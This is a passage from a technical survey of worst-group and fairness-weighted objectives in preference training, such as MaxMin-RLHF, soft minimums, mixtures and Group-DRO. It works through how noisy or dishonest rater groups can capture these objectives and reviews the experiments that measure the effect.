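The subtraction removes the effect of each group's zero point, and the product removes the effect of its scale, because doubling one group's rewards doubles the product for every policy and leaves the ranking unchanged. A group therefore gains nothing by flattening or exaggerating all its preferences by the same factor, although it can still lie about which response it prefers. Noise that shrinks all of a group's reward gaps equally also leaves the ranking unchanged.

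In the earlier example, D's favourite response leaves each of the other three groups 0.6 worse off. The bargaining rule chooses that response 25% of the time, whether D gains 0.1 or 0.8. With fifty other groups, it would choose it about 2% of the time. This protects against capture by limiting D's influence to its share of the groups.

The drawback is that the rule ignores how much is at stake. It also rescales a nearly flat reward model to the full range, so chance errors in D's 25 comparisons could count as firm preferences. The result also depends on which response sets the minimum. If the policy could also produce gibberish that everyone hates, all the baselines would drop and the rule would behave more like an average.

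### How much weight a captured group can reach

If all rewards lie within a range $R$, the most weight a soft minimum can give one group out of $N$ is

$$w_{\max} = \frac{e^{R/\tau}}{e^{R/\tau} + N - 1}$$

With four groups, a range of 1 and a temperature of 0.4, the ceiling is about 0.80. At a temperature of 0.1 it is above 0.999, which gives almost no protection. More groups lower the ceiling. With fifty groups and a temperature of 0.4, it is about 0.20.

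Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural range. With four groups, D holds 95% of the weight once its reward is about four temperatures below the others', which is a gap of 1.6 at a temperature of 0.4. A gap of that size is ordinary, since in the Bradley-Terry model it means that raters pick the better response 83% of the time. Raising the temperature widens the gap that D needs, but at any temperature a group with a low enough reward can still take almost all the weight. The loss in direct preference optimisation has no upper limit either.

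A developer can restore the ceiling by clipping rewards to a fixed range. *Projection Optimization* assumes rewards between 0 and a constant, and Park and colleagues assume a bound on either side of zero. But after clipping, a group well below the lower limit gets the same score as one at the limit, and the objective doesn't register small improvements for either.

Limiting a group's weight doesn't always limit its influence. Park and colleagues give an example in which one rater wants the model to choose the first of two answers 60% of the time, while everyone else wants 20%. Their minimum rule takes the lowest probability any rater gives to each answer, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. If the lone rater claims to want 87%, the first answer gets the 60% that rater actually wanted, however many other raters there are.

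At $\alpha = 0$, their rule replaces the minimum with the geometric mean of the probabilities, so it averages the raters' log-probabilities with equal weights. With four raters, the honest result is 28%, and the same lie raises it only to 36%. But the rater can still raise it to 60% by claiming to want 99.7%. A fixed weight of one quarter doesn't prevent this, because nothing limits how extreme a claim can be.

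So reward-based methods need a limit on rewards as well as on weights. Direct preference optimisation already has a similar limit, because the gradient of each comparison's loss with respect to the policy's log-odds is at most $\beta$ in magnitude, however badly the policy ranks the pair. A weight limit therefore restricts a group's influence more in the loss-based method of Ramesh and colleagues than in MaxMin-RLHF.

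### Mixtures and caps

Ramesh and colleagues describe a mixture of the average and the worst case, in which a group's total weight is

$$(1-\chi)\,\mu_g + \chi\,\alpha_g$$

The developer chooses $\chi$ and the base weights $\mu_g$, and the adversarial weights $\alpha_g$ go to the group with the highest loss. With four equally weighted groups and $\chi = 0.5$, no group's weight can exceed 0.625 or fall below 0.125, whatever its loss.

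The ratio of these two numbers limits the exchange rate, meaning the total loss the rule will impose on the other groups to gain one unit for D. D can have at most five times the weight of any other group, so the limit here is five units. Arrow objected that maximin's exchange rate has no limit. For a soft minimum the limit is $e^{R/\tau}$, or about 12 with a range of 1 and a temperature of 0.4.

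The even mixture offers less protection when there are many groups. With fifty, one group's weight can still reach 0.51, and the exchange rate rises to 51. Setting the base weights by group size doesn't help much, because D, with 0.3% of the comparisons, could still reach just over half of the weight.

The mixture protects better against a group with an extreme score, but the soft minimum protects better against a group that comes out lowest by chance. The mixture gives the lowest-scoring group a weight of 0.625 however small the gap. Suppose all the groups are equally well served, but D's measured win rate is ten points too low, a typical error with 25 comparisons. The mixture gives D 0.625, while a soft minimum at a temperature of 0.4 gives it only 0.30.

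Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, propose a cap because a few "outlier" groups can take over the worst-group objective, especially when an algorithm has formed the groups automatically. With $m$ groups, no group may have a weight above $1/(pm)$. Training then minimises the average loss of the worst fraction $p$ of groups, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk. With four groups and $p = 0.5$, the two worst-off groups get half the weight each. At $p = 0.25$ the cap is 1, and the rule is ordinary worst-group training again. (*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) counts from the other end, so that level 0 is the average.)

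The cap works only if the developer sets $p$ well above the share of groups that might be captured. If two of the four groups have noisy labels and $p = 0.5$, those two can together take all the weight. The cap also gives no weight to groups outside the worst fraction, so the exchange rate against them is unlimited.

Mixing in some of the average fixes this. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) combines the mean with conditional value at risk. An equal combination at $p=0.5$ would give the two worst-off of four groups 0.375 each and the others 0.125 each, so the exchange rate would be 3. Soma and colleagues allow any weights that don't increase from the worst-off group to the best-off, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

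The table compares the rules for four groups with rewards between 0 and 1. The middle column shows the running example, where group D has a reward of 0.2 and the others have 0.6.

| Rule | D's weight in the example | Highest possible weight | Highest exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| Soft minimum, temperature 0.1 | 0.95 | over 0.999 | about 22,000 |
| Soft minimum, temperature 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 12 |
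| Geometric mean | 0.50 | approaches 1 | no limit |
| Even mixture | 0.625 | 0.625 | 5 |
| Average of the worst half | 0.50 | 0.50 | no limit |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

### Penalties on uneven weights

Several recent papers keep the worst-group objective but penalise weights for straying from equality. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) writes the objective as

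$$\min_\theta \max_{z}\left[\sum_g z_g L_g(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(z \,\|\, u)\right]$$

where $u$ gives every group the same weight. This looks like a different remedy, but the inner maximum has an exact solution, which is $\lambda \ln\big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_g e^{L_g/\lambda}\big)$ for $G$ groups. It is a soft minimum with temperature $\lambda$, so it has the same ceilings and the same weakness when losses are unbounded.

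A useful variation on the penalty version is to make the reference weights unequal, which *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) allows. The paper introduces the penalty to stop the weights from collapsing onto a single group. If the developer set the reference weights to each group's share of the comparisons, D's weight in the running example would be 15% at a temperature of 0.1 and under 1% at 0.4. This would take group size into account, but a genuine minority with little data would lose nearly all its protection.

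The penalty also has to act on the group weights. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) adds it to the loss that trains the model, where the weights are fixed numbers, so it doesn't change the model's gradient. It can prevent collapse only if the rule that updates the weights includes it too.

Other measures of distance give different weights. Under a chi-square penalty, a group's weight rises linearly with its loss relative to the average, at least while every group keeps some weight. In the running example, a penalty strength of 0.4 gives D a weight of 0.34. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler penalty, the chi-square penalty can give the other groups zero weight. With four groups, this happens once D's loss exceeds every other group's loss by eight times the penalty strength.

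Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove a guarantee for penalties of both kinds under arbitrary label noise, which sounds like exactly what a developer with noisy groups needs. They study a single artificial neuron trained on several groups with squared loss. The benchmark is the neuron $w_*$ that does best under the penalised worst-case objective, and $\lambda^*$ is the worst-case weighting for that neuron. Their algorithm finds a neuron $\hat w$ with

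$$\sum_i \lambda_i^* L_i(\hat w) \;\le\; C \max_i L_i(w_*) + \epsilon$$

for some constant $C$ greater than 1. They need a constant of this kind because, even with one group, no efficient algorithm can match the best neuron exactly in this setting.

We can learn little about capture from the guarantee, because its right-hand side is the benchmark's loss on its worst group, and a noisy group raises that bound for every group. If one group has an irreducible error of 0.25 and the rest have almost none, the bound allows errors above 0.25 on the clean groups as well. The benchmark may itself be a captured solution, in which case the algorithm is merely good at finding it. The guarantee also holds with no penalty, so the penalty isn't the source of the robustness. In the analysis, a larger penalty reduces the number of steps the algorithm needs.

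### What softening costs

Like the minimum, all of these rules weight groups by their scores alone, regardless of why a score is low. A setting that limits a noisy group's influence therefore also limits how much training helps a badly served group.

Li and colleagues also allow $t$ to be negative in the tilted loss, which shrinks the influence of large losses. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes a positive $t$ as encouraging fairness between groups and a negative $t$ as giving robustness against outlier groups. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) likewise treats fairness and robustness as opposite ends of one scale. A developer who wants to protect a struggling group and ignore a corrupted one would therefore need $t$ to be both positive and negative.

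But equal weights don't always lead to equal results, because training also depends on how much each group stands to gain. The next table uses the two-response example again, in which D's favourite leaves each of the other three groups 0.6 worse off. It shows how often each rule produces D's favourite when D gains 0.1 from it and when D gains 0.8, ignoring the divergence penalty.

| Rule | D gains 0.1 | D gains 0.8 |
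|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 100% | 57% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 0.1 | 73% | 51% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 0.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 0.4 | 0% | 34% |
| Even mixture | 0% | 57% |
| Nash bargaining | 25% | 25% |
| Average | 0% | 0% |

A soft minimum at 0.4 stops D from imposing a large loss on everyone for a small benefit. When D has a lot to gain, the same setting gives it a reward of 0.37, compared with 0.56 under the minimum. The even mixture does better here because it prevents the large loss in the first case and still gives D the full gain in the second.

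That success depends on accurate rewards. In this example, the even mixture helps D only if D's measured gain is above 0.36. Suppose D's true gain is 0.8, but its raters carelessly flip 30% of their labels. Its measured gain is then about 0.31, so the mixture never gives D the response it prefers, though the minimum would still have helped. Softening therefore does the most harm when a group is both poorly served and inaccurately measured, as small minorities may well be.

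When helping D doesn't hurt the other groups, softening matters much less. D keeps a positive weight under the soft minimum and the mixture, so training still improves its answers, but more slowly.

Treating individual labels and groups separately can avoid the conflict. Li and colleagues describe a hierarchical version with a different $t$ at each level, which they use for data with both noisy examples and imbalanced classes. A developer could set a negative $t$ within each group, to give less weight to comparisons that look wrong, and a positive $t$ between groups. With $t=-1$ inside a group and a 20% flip rate, the lowest attainable loss falls from 0.50 to $-\ln 0.8$, about 0.22. The best policy then always gives the answer the group really prefers, whereas ordinary training would give that answer 80% probability. But if 20% of the group's members sincerely disagree with the rest, the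 same setting treats their labels as noise, and the policy never gives their answer.

These rules can also be combined with the remedies from earlier sections. For instance, a soft minimum applied to regret would not give a group extra weight for having a high noise floor, and it would limit the damage when the estimate of that floor is wrong.

### Choosing the temperature, cap or mixture

No source offers a principled way to choose the setting. Park and colleagues justify their formula with six axioms from social choice theory. Under one of these, the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one shouldn't lower welfare. This rules out positive values of $\alpha$, but every negative value satisfies all six axioms. In their experiment, which combined scores for three qualities of a summary rather than the views of different groups, they tried $\alpha$ at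 −1, 0, 1 and ±∞ and printed sample outputs. *Projection Optimization* takes its exponent as given. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) object in *APPA* that Park and colleagues set $\alpha$ by hand and keep it fixed. They replace it with weights that adapt during training, but their own method has a temperature set by hand at 0.1.

Machine learning developers usually tune a setting like the temperature on held-out data, but they need a measure of success to do so. If they pick the temperature that gives the best worst-group loss on fresh comparisons, a noisy group can determine that loss too, and the tuning will favour whichever temperature serves that group. If they use average loss instead, the tuning will favour no protection at all. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which uses a related family of weights, reports that overly aggressive settings collapse into winner-take-all training, while weak ones stay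 close to the plain average. This helps a developer recognise the extremes but not choose between the settings in the middle.

A developer can at least choose on explicit grounds. If the aim is to keep any group's weight below a ceiling $m$, the soft minimum needs a temperature of at least

$$\tau = \frac{R}{\ln\big(m(N-1)/(1-m)\big)}$$

for a ceiling above the equal share. With four groups and a range of 1, matching the even mixture's ceiling of 0.625 takes a temperature of 0.62. For a cap, the relevant question is how many groups might have unusable labels.

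The exchange rate is probably the best place to start, because people who know nothing about training can discuss it. They can say whether the other groups should give up a total of two, five or twenty units for the worst-off group to gain one. Their answer is a value judgement, and it assumes that a unit of reward means about the same to every group. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* proposes a small portfolio of policies that together cover a range of values of $p$, so the people responsible don't have to fix the answer in advance and can compare what the policies do before they commit to one.

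## Controlled experiments in classification

Theory can show how capture happens, but measuring how much damage it does in practice requires experiments. Researchers first measured this in classifiers, which assign an image or a text to a category. They can set a group's size and its number of wrong labels exactly, then test the trained model against labels they know to be correct.

They tested group distributionally robust optimisation (Group-DRO), which Ramesh and colleagues later adapted to preferences. Both methods raise a group's weight when its loss is high, so findings about which groups gain weight should carry over fairly well to preferences.

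### Setting noise and group size by hand

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, trained a linear classifier on three artificial problems. In the first, each example had two features, and its correct label depended on whether their sum was positive. The three groups, of 450, 450 and 100 examples, all followed this rule. The researchers reversed 20% of the training labels in the first group but kept every test label correct.

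A linear classifier can't memorise individual reversed labels, so the first group's loss stayed above the others', and Group-DRO trained only on that group. Over six runs, its worst-group test loss averaged 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the researchers' own method. Its learned parameters also varied more between runs (variance 1.88 against 0.32).

The noisy group was one of the two largest, so noise alone is enough for capture. The result also fits the threshold derived earlier, under which a noisy group takes all the weight if the groups disagree less often than its labels flip. Here the groups never disagreed, which also limited the damage because the noisy labels still followed the right rule on average. Training on them mostly made the model less confident and less precise. The experiment compared only the two methods, so it doesn't show whether Group-DRO did worse than ordinary average-loss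 training.

The second problem tested the effect of group size, with groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples. The boundary between the two labels turned by 30 degrees from one group to the next, so the middle group's boundary was the best compromise. Group-DRO split the weight equally between the two outer groups, one of which had only two examples. Each of those two examples had 250 times the weight it would have had under equal weighting.

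Group-DRO's worst-group loss was 0.77, against 0.59 for the other method, which trained mostly on the 499 examples in the middle. Both methods were moving toward the middle, and balancing the outer groups is a sensible way to find it, but two points give little information about where a boundary lies.

In the third problem, a misleading extra feature always matched the label in one group of 490, matched it 60% of the time in another group of 490, and always contradicted it in a group of 20. Group-DRO divided its weight between the first group and the group of 20. Its worst-group loss was 0.70, against 0.43.

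Piratla and colleagues then repeated all three tests with a deep neural network and images of handwritten digits, using groups of 4,900, 4,900 and 200. Group-DRO's worst-group accuracy was 85.9% against 88.8% with label noise, 80.6% against 85.0% with rotated digits, and 95.0% against 96.4% with misleading colours. So capture isn't limited to linear models, though most of these differences were modest.

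### Training on the group that helps the others

The researchers' own method, Common Gradient Descent, trains on the group whose update would most reduce the average loss across all groups. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss of group $i$ and $g_i$ for its gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to affect that loss most. The version they used in practice updates the weights by

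$$\alpha_i \;\leftarrow\; \alpha_i \exp\!\Big(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{\ell_i\,\ell_j}\,\cos(g_i, g_j)\Big)$$

and rescales them to sum to one. The cosine is 1 when two groups need the same change to the model and −1 when they need opposite changes. If the groups don't affect each other at all, only $\ell_i$ remains in the exponent and the rule is the same as Group-DRO.

A small calculation shows how this resists noise. If the model gives just over 80% probability to the correct answer, a group with 20% of its labels reversed has a loss of about 0.50, and each of two clean groups has a loss of about 0.22. More confidence would lower the clean groups' losses but raise the noisy group's, so its gradient is opposite to theirs. The sum in the exponent is −0.17 for the noisy group and 0.11 for each clean group, so weight moves away from the noisy group. Under Group-DRO, the exponents would be proportional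 to the losses, 0.50 and 0.22, so weight would move towards the noisy group.

This protection needs at least three groups. With only two, the term that compares them is the same for both and cancels in the rescaling, leaving Group-DRO's update. With one clean group and one noisy group, the two methods would therefore produce the same weights.

The rule poses a more serious problem for preference training, because it treats a minority that sincerely disagrees much as it treats a noisy group. Suppose groups A, B and C all need the same change and group D needs the opposite one. By the formula, D gains weight relative to the others only if its loss is more than nine times theirs. Against ten like-minded groups, its loss would have to be a hundred times theirs. Piratla and colleagues' convergence theorem also concerns the average loss across groups, not the worst. In classification, what helps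 most groups often helps the minority too, because they share a right answer, but this isn't guaranteed when people want different things from a model.

The method did well on standard datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent unless it states otherwise.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Group-DRO | Common Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0 | 48.5 | 65.6 |
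| Waterbirds | 61.2 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 45.2 | 86.1 | 90.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 69.0 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 56.0 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| FMoW (land use, later years) | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours, new hospitals, average accuracy) | 70.3 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| PovertyMap (same countries, correlation) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| PovertyMap (new countries, correlation) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

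Group-DRO beat average-loss training by a wide margin on the first five datasets, where a misleading correlation hurts some groups. It did worse in the last four rows. This is weak evidence of capture in real data, though it is sometimes cited as such. On Camelyon17 the gap is under 2 points, while results varied between runs by 6 or 7. Three of the four rows also come from tests on years, hospitals or countries that were not in the training data, which is a different problem from capture.

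Piratla and colleagues suggest that label quality on FMoW and PovertyMap varies by region. This could explain the PovertyMap result, since its training groups are urban and rural areas of different countries. This explanation is less convincing for FMoW, where the training groups are years.

### Regret under unequal noise

In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) directly tested the theoretical case for ranking groups by regret. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond from dark hair. The four groups combine hair colour with gender. The researchers replaced half the labels in the two dark-haired groups with coin flips, which makes about a quarter of those groups' labels wrong. They then compared Group-DRO, Agarwal and Zhang's regret method and their own new method. The table shows how many percentage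 points each group's accuracy fell below the best result for that group.

| Group | Labels | Group-DRO | Regret method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | noisy | 3.63 | 3.63 | 4.66 |
| Dark-haired men | noisy | 2.80 | 4.01 | 8.59 |
| Blond women | clean | 14.56 | 6.77 | 9.80 |
| Blond men | clean | 28.89 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The two noisy groups are the largest in the dataset and blond men are the smallest, so capture here benefited the majority at the expense of the group that worst-group training should have protected. With the original labels, the worst regret was 10.00 for both Group-DRO and the regret method, and 13.33 for the new method. The regret method therefore lost no accuracy in this test when there was no noise.

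The exact figures should be read with caution. Hastings and colleagues report no variation between runs, and the standard test set contains only 180 blond men, so the difference between 28.89 and 10.00 comes from 34 photographs. Still, the direction of the difference matches both the theory and a simulation in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024). In that simulation, as the differences in noise between groups grew, Group-DRO's estimate moved towards the noisier groups and its worst regret rose substantially, while three other methods remained stable. Statisticians who combine medical or social experiments from several sites face the same risk. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) warns that a worst-loss rule may overfit to a few noisy sites.

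Hastings and colleagues also tested groups that disagree. In artificial data, half the groups followed the curve $x^2$ with a lot of noise, and the other half followed $x^2+1$ with very little. Group-DRO's fit moved towards the noisy groups' curve. The fits from both alternatives settled about halfway between the two curves.

Their own method avoids estimating each group's lowest attainable loss. It trains a second network, $f$, to look for patterns in the errors of the main model, $h$, by maximising

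$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\,(Y - h(X))\,f(X) - f(X)^2\,\big]$$

within each group, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the label. Random labelling errors have no pattern for $f$ to find, so they average out. If $f$ is flexible enough, the maximum equals the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the true probability of the label. The main model trains to reduce this distance for the group where it is largest.

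The new method is faster than the regret method because a single additional network can serve all the groups. On CelebA, Group-DRO took 4 hours 49 minutes, the new method took 7 hours 28 minutes, and the regret method took about 12 and a half hours, most of it spent training a separate model for each of the four groups. A developer with dozens of rater groups would care more about the time saved than about a few points of regret.

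In these tests, a classifier only has to pick the more common label, which is still the correct hair colour when a quarter of the labels are wrong. A language model trained on preferences also responds to how large the majority is, a difficulty these tests leave out. Regret doesn't undo the weakening effect of noise described earlier, so a method can score well on CelebA and still give a noisy group less than it should.

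### Uncertain examples instead of high-loss ones

When nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to, a common approach is to train a second model on extra copies of the examples that a first model gets wrong. The idea is that minority examples will be among the errors, but examples with reversed labels will be too.

*Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect of reversing labels at random in the bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues had used. With clean labels, Just Train Twice, a well-known method of this type, got 84.6% accuracy on the worst group. Its accuracy on that group fell to 56.5% at a 10% flip rate and 6.0% at 20%.

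With only two possible answers, 6% accuracy means that the model had learned nearly the opposite of the right rule for that group. This might happen if the first model's only errors are on the examples with reversed labels. When those examples make up 20% of the data, adding more than three extra copies of each makes them the majority.

Oh and colleagues instead selected examples on which the first model was unsure. A model's uncertainty about a photograph depends on the photograph, not its label, so a flipped label doesn't by itself get an example selected. This works only if the first model hasn't memorised the wrong labels and isn't overconfident. To prevent both, they used a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, added a penalty on confident predictions, and averaged over several versions of the model. Worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with clean labels and 83.2% with 20% of labels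 flipped. A rival method that estimates group membership did better with clean labels, at 88.7%, but fell to 80.3% with flipped ones.

The experiment is better evidence about finding useful examples than about capture, because the noise was equally common in every group and the comparison did not include Group-DRO. The idea would also be harder to apply to preferences. A reward model may be uncertain about a pair of responses because it was trained on too few similar pairs, in which case more weight would help, or because raters are evenly split, in which case more weight would achieve little. Oh and colleagues suggest separating these two kinds of uncertainty in future work.

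### Malicious participants

Federated learning offers the closest parallel to a rater group that lies. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the updates. Because the data stays with the clients, the server can't inspect it, so a malicious client can send any update.

Making a federated learning system fairer tends to make it easier to attack. A widely used fairness method called q-fair federated learning multiplies each client's update by that client's loss raised to a power $q$. Suppose three clients each have a loss of 0.20 and a fourth, whose labels are coin flips, has a loss of 0.69. The fourth gets 54% of the weight at $q=1$, 80% at $q=2$ and over 99% at $q=5$. If it falsely reported a loss of 10, it would get 94% at $q=1$. A developer who holds the raters' labels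 can calculate the losses directly, so dishonest raters could affect them only through the labels they give.

Defences against malicious clients usually look for unusual updates, but honest clients with unusual data send those too. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Basharat, Bian and colleagues (2025) combine q-fair learning with a filter that removes a set number of the largest and smallest updates, and report that this improves both robustness and fairness. The two parts could still work against each other. A badly served client needs a large change to the model, so it tends to send a large update, which the filter may remove. A client with noisy labels whose loss has reached its floor needs no change on average, so its update is small. Removing the smallest updates might catch this client, but also clients that the model already serves well.

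*Ditto* (2020) gives each client its own model, kept close to a shared one, so that clients compete less over a single set of parameters. The paper reports benefits for both fairness and robustness, but the method doesn't help a developer who has to release one model for everybody. *FedTilt* (2025) uses tilted losses between clients and within each client's data, much like the two-level scheme described earlier, and claims both fairness and resistance to persistent outliers.

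More recent work considers attackers who know about these defences. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model treat groups less fairly while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged. The malicious updates look like honest ones, so filters based on size or distance miss them. To counter these attacks, *Fairis* weights clients by an explicit fairness score. The equivalent in preference training might be a rater group that answers honestly on most questions and lies on a few contested ones. To catch it, a developer would need a measure of fair treatment that the group's own answers couldn't influence. The problem remains open, and other recent proposals include *FUSE* (2026), which screens updates in q-fair learning, and *FairMean* (2026), which deals with deliberately wrong labels.

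There are also mathematical guarantees for corrupted data, though not for this exact problem. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) study models meant to work even if future data differ somewhat from the training data. They allow an attacker to see the whole training set and replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of it, and their algorithm estimates the worst-case loss with an error proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. They also note that some related objectives, including conditional value at risk, provably give extreme data points more weight and so can amplify the damage from corruption.

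The guarantee requires $\epsilon$ to be below one half, which is reasonable for a whole dataset but not for a small group. Group D's 25 comparisons make up only 0.3% of the pool of 7,525, so D could be entirely malicious without exceeding the limit for the whole pool. But if the developer has to protect each group separately, an entirely malicious D would exceed the limit because all of its data would be corrupt. Robust statistics couldn't recover D's real preferences from D's labels alone, since the group would have no honest labels to compare the corrupt ones with.

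### Testing without a right answer

The classification experiments rely on correct test labels, which preference data rarely have. Developers usually evaluate a model on more comparisons from the same raters, who are likely to make the same kinds of mistakes, and this can reverse a test's result.

Suppose one model gives 80% probability to the answer that every group really prefers, and another gives it 90%. The second is better for every group, with a loss of 0.11 on correct labels compared with 0.22 for the first. But if one group reverses 20% of its labels in the test data as well as the training data, that group's loss is 0.50 under the first model and 0.54 under the second. A developer comparing worst-group losses would choose the first model, even though training on the noisy group alone would produce the same model.

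Piratla and colleagues knew which labels were wrong because they had reversed those labels themselves. With real raters, a developer often can't tell careless labels from sincere disagreement. If the disagreement is sincere, the 80% model describes the group accurately, and the 90% model overstates how much its members agree.

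## Controlled experiments in training language models on group preferences

Preferences have no right answer, so researchers who train language models on group preferences usually take labels from a formula, a classifier, another language model or survey percentages instead of human raters. They then know what each group wants and can score the trained model against it. These substitutes seldom make the mistakes that hurried or confused people make, so the experiments reveal more about small groups than about noisy ones.

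### The original tests of MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method, MaxMin-RLHF, on IMDb film reviews using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The majority group supplied 80% of the preference data and preferred positive reviews, while the minority supplied 20% and preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier generated the majority's labels by choosing the more positive of two reviews, and a length count generated the minority's by choosing the shorter. Training with a single reward model fitted to the pooled labels produced reviews that were very positive but longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

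This was an easy case for maximin because the two groups' preferences hardly conflicted. The majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so each group could get nearly everything it wanted with almost no loss to the other. Capture does most of its damage when one group's gain is another's loss, and there was little such conflict in this task.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the raters using prompts that described each group's tastes. There were three pairs of groups, and each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, the clustering procedure had placed every user in the right group.

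GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 test instructions with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model.

| Group | MaxMin-RLHF, groups equal | Single reward model, groups equal | Single reward model, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, group A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Pair 1, group B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
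| Pair 2, group A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Pair 2, group B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Pair 3, group A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Pair 3, group B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

With a single reward model, the outnumbered group's win rate was below 50% in all three pairs, so GPT-4 judged that preference training had made the model worse for that group. The problem was already present in the reward model. In the first pair, it predicted group B's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but 42% of the time when B was outnumbered ten to one, which is worse than guessing.

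These results are good evidence that averaging can neglect a minority, but weaker evidence for maximin. MaxMin-RLHF was trained on equal-sized groups, so the fair comparison is with the single reward model that was also trained on equal-sized groups. Compared with that model, MaxMin-RLHF raised the worse-off group's win rate by 5.5 points in the first pair, 0.8 in the second and 2.9 in the third. With only 50 instructions, the standard error of one win rate is about 7 points, so the agreement across the three pairs is stronger evidence than any single difference.

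Neither experiment tested unequal noise between groups. In the film review experiment, the classifier and the length count applied their rules to every pair without error. In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated both groups, so any inconsistency in its labels was probably similar for both. GPT-4 was also the judge, and would have tended to repeat any mistakes it had made as a rater.

The clean labels may also have made the clustering look more reliable than it would be with human raters. The procedure assigns each rater to the group whose reward model gives the rater's choices the highest probability. Suppose one group's model typically gives 90% probability to the answer it scores higher, the other group's model gives 70%, and a careless rater picks at random. The average log-probability of the random picks is −1.20 under the first model and −0.78 under the second, so the careless rater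 is assigned to the second group. Other careless raters would be assigned there too, and refitting the model would flatten that group's rewards further. If the developer centres each group's rewards, flatter rewards make a group more likely to set the minimum. Clustering could therefore gather scattered careless raters into a noisy group that captures the training, even if no real group was noisy.

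### Groups of unequal size and difficulty

Ramesh and colleagues varied group size and difficulty in an artificial problem. Each prompt was a point in a square, there were eight possible responses, and a known formula gave the rewards. Two groups supplied 300 comparisons in total, and the policy was a model with four adjustable weights. The groups differed in size, in which responses they compared, or in both, and the researchers repeated each test 20 times.

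The experiments compared worst-group training with ordinary direct preference optimisation and with a version that weights each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size. In all three settings, worst-group training had the lowest maximum group loss and the lowest maximum reward error, which is the gap in true reward between a group's best response and the one the policy ranked first. Size weighting came fairly close when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but compared different responses, size weighting had no effect because every comparison got the same weight.

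The difference in responses between the groups is the closest this experiment comes to a difference in noise. Ramesh and colleagues explain that a group is easier to learn from when the responses it compares are far apart in reward. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, a group that compares responses with nearly equal rewards will also contradict itself more often, which raises its noise floor. Worst-group training still reduced the largest true error, so a moderate difference in difficulty does not always lead to harmful capture. However, no labels were reversed, and with only two groups and four weights it is hard to say how far the result extends.

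The conflict between the groups was also unusual. In the main version of the problem, the formulas give both groups the same true reward for every response, but the policy receives the features in a different order for each group, so weights that rank responses well for one group rank them badly for the other. The experiment therefore tests how worst-group training divides a model's limited capacity between groups, which is a real problem for language models too, but it doesn't test how the method settles a disagreement between them.

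For a realistic test, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, on international opinion surveys. The groups were Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). They compared identity preference optimisation, a relative of direct preference optimisation that uses a squared loss, with a robust version that used the same loss. Over five runs, the robust version lowered the highest country loss, raised the lowest country accuracy and narrowed the differences between countries.

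This experiment did not test tiny or noisy groups. The largest country had only 2.3 times as much data as the smallest. The two countries that gained weight were second and fifth in the researchers' numbering, which would be Egypt and Japan if it follows the order above, and Japan had the most data. The labels also left out disagreement within each country. Each comparison marked the country's most popular answer as preferred over another answer chosen at random. A country that split 51 to 49 on a question therefore supplied the same label as a unanimous one, and a country's labels for the same pair of answers could not contradict each other.

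The squared loss, which penalises the distance between the policy's preference margin and a fixed target, would also have a noise floor with contradictory labels. At a 20% flip rate, the loss is lowest when the margin is 60% of the target, and 64% of the starting loss remains. For direct preference optimisation, about 72% remains, so switching to the squared loss would reduce the problem only slightly.

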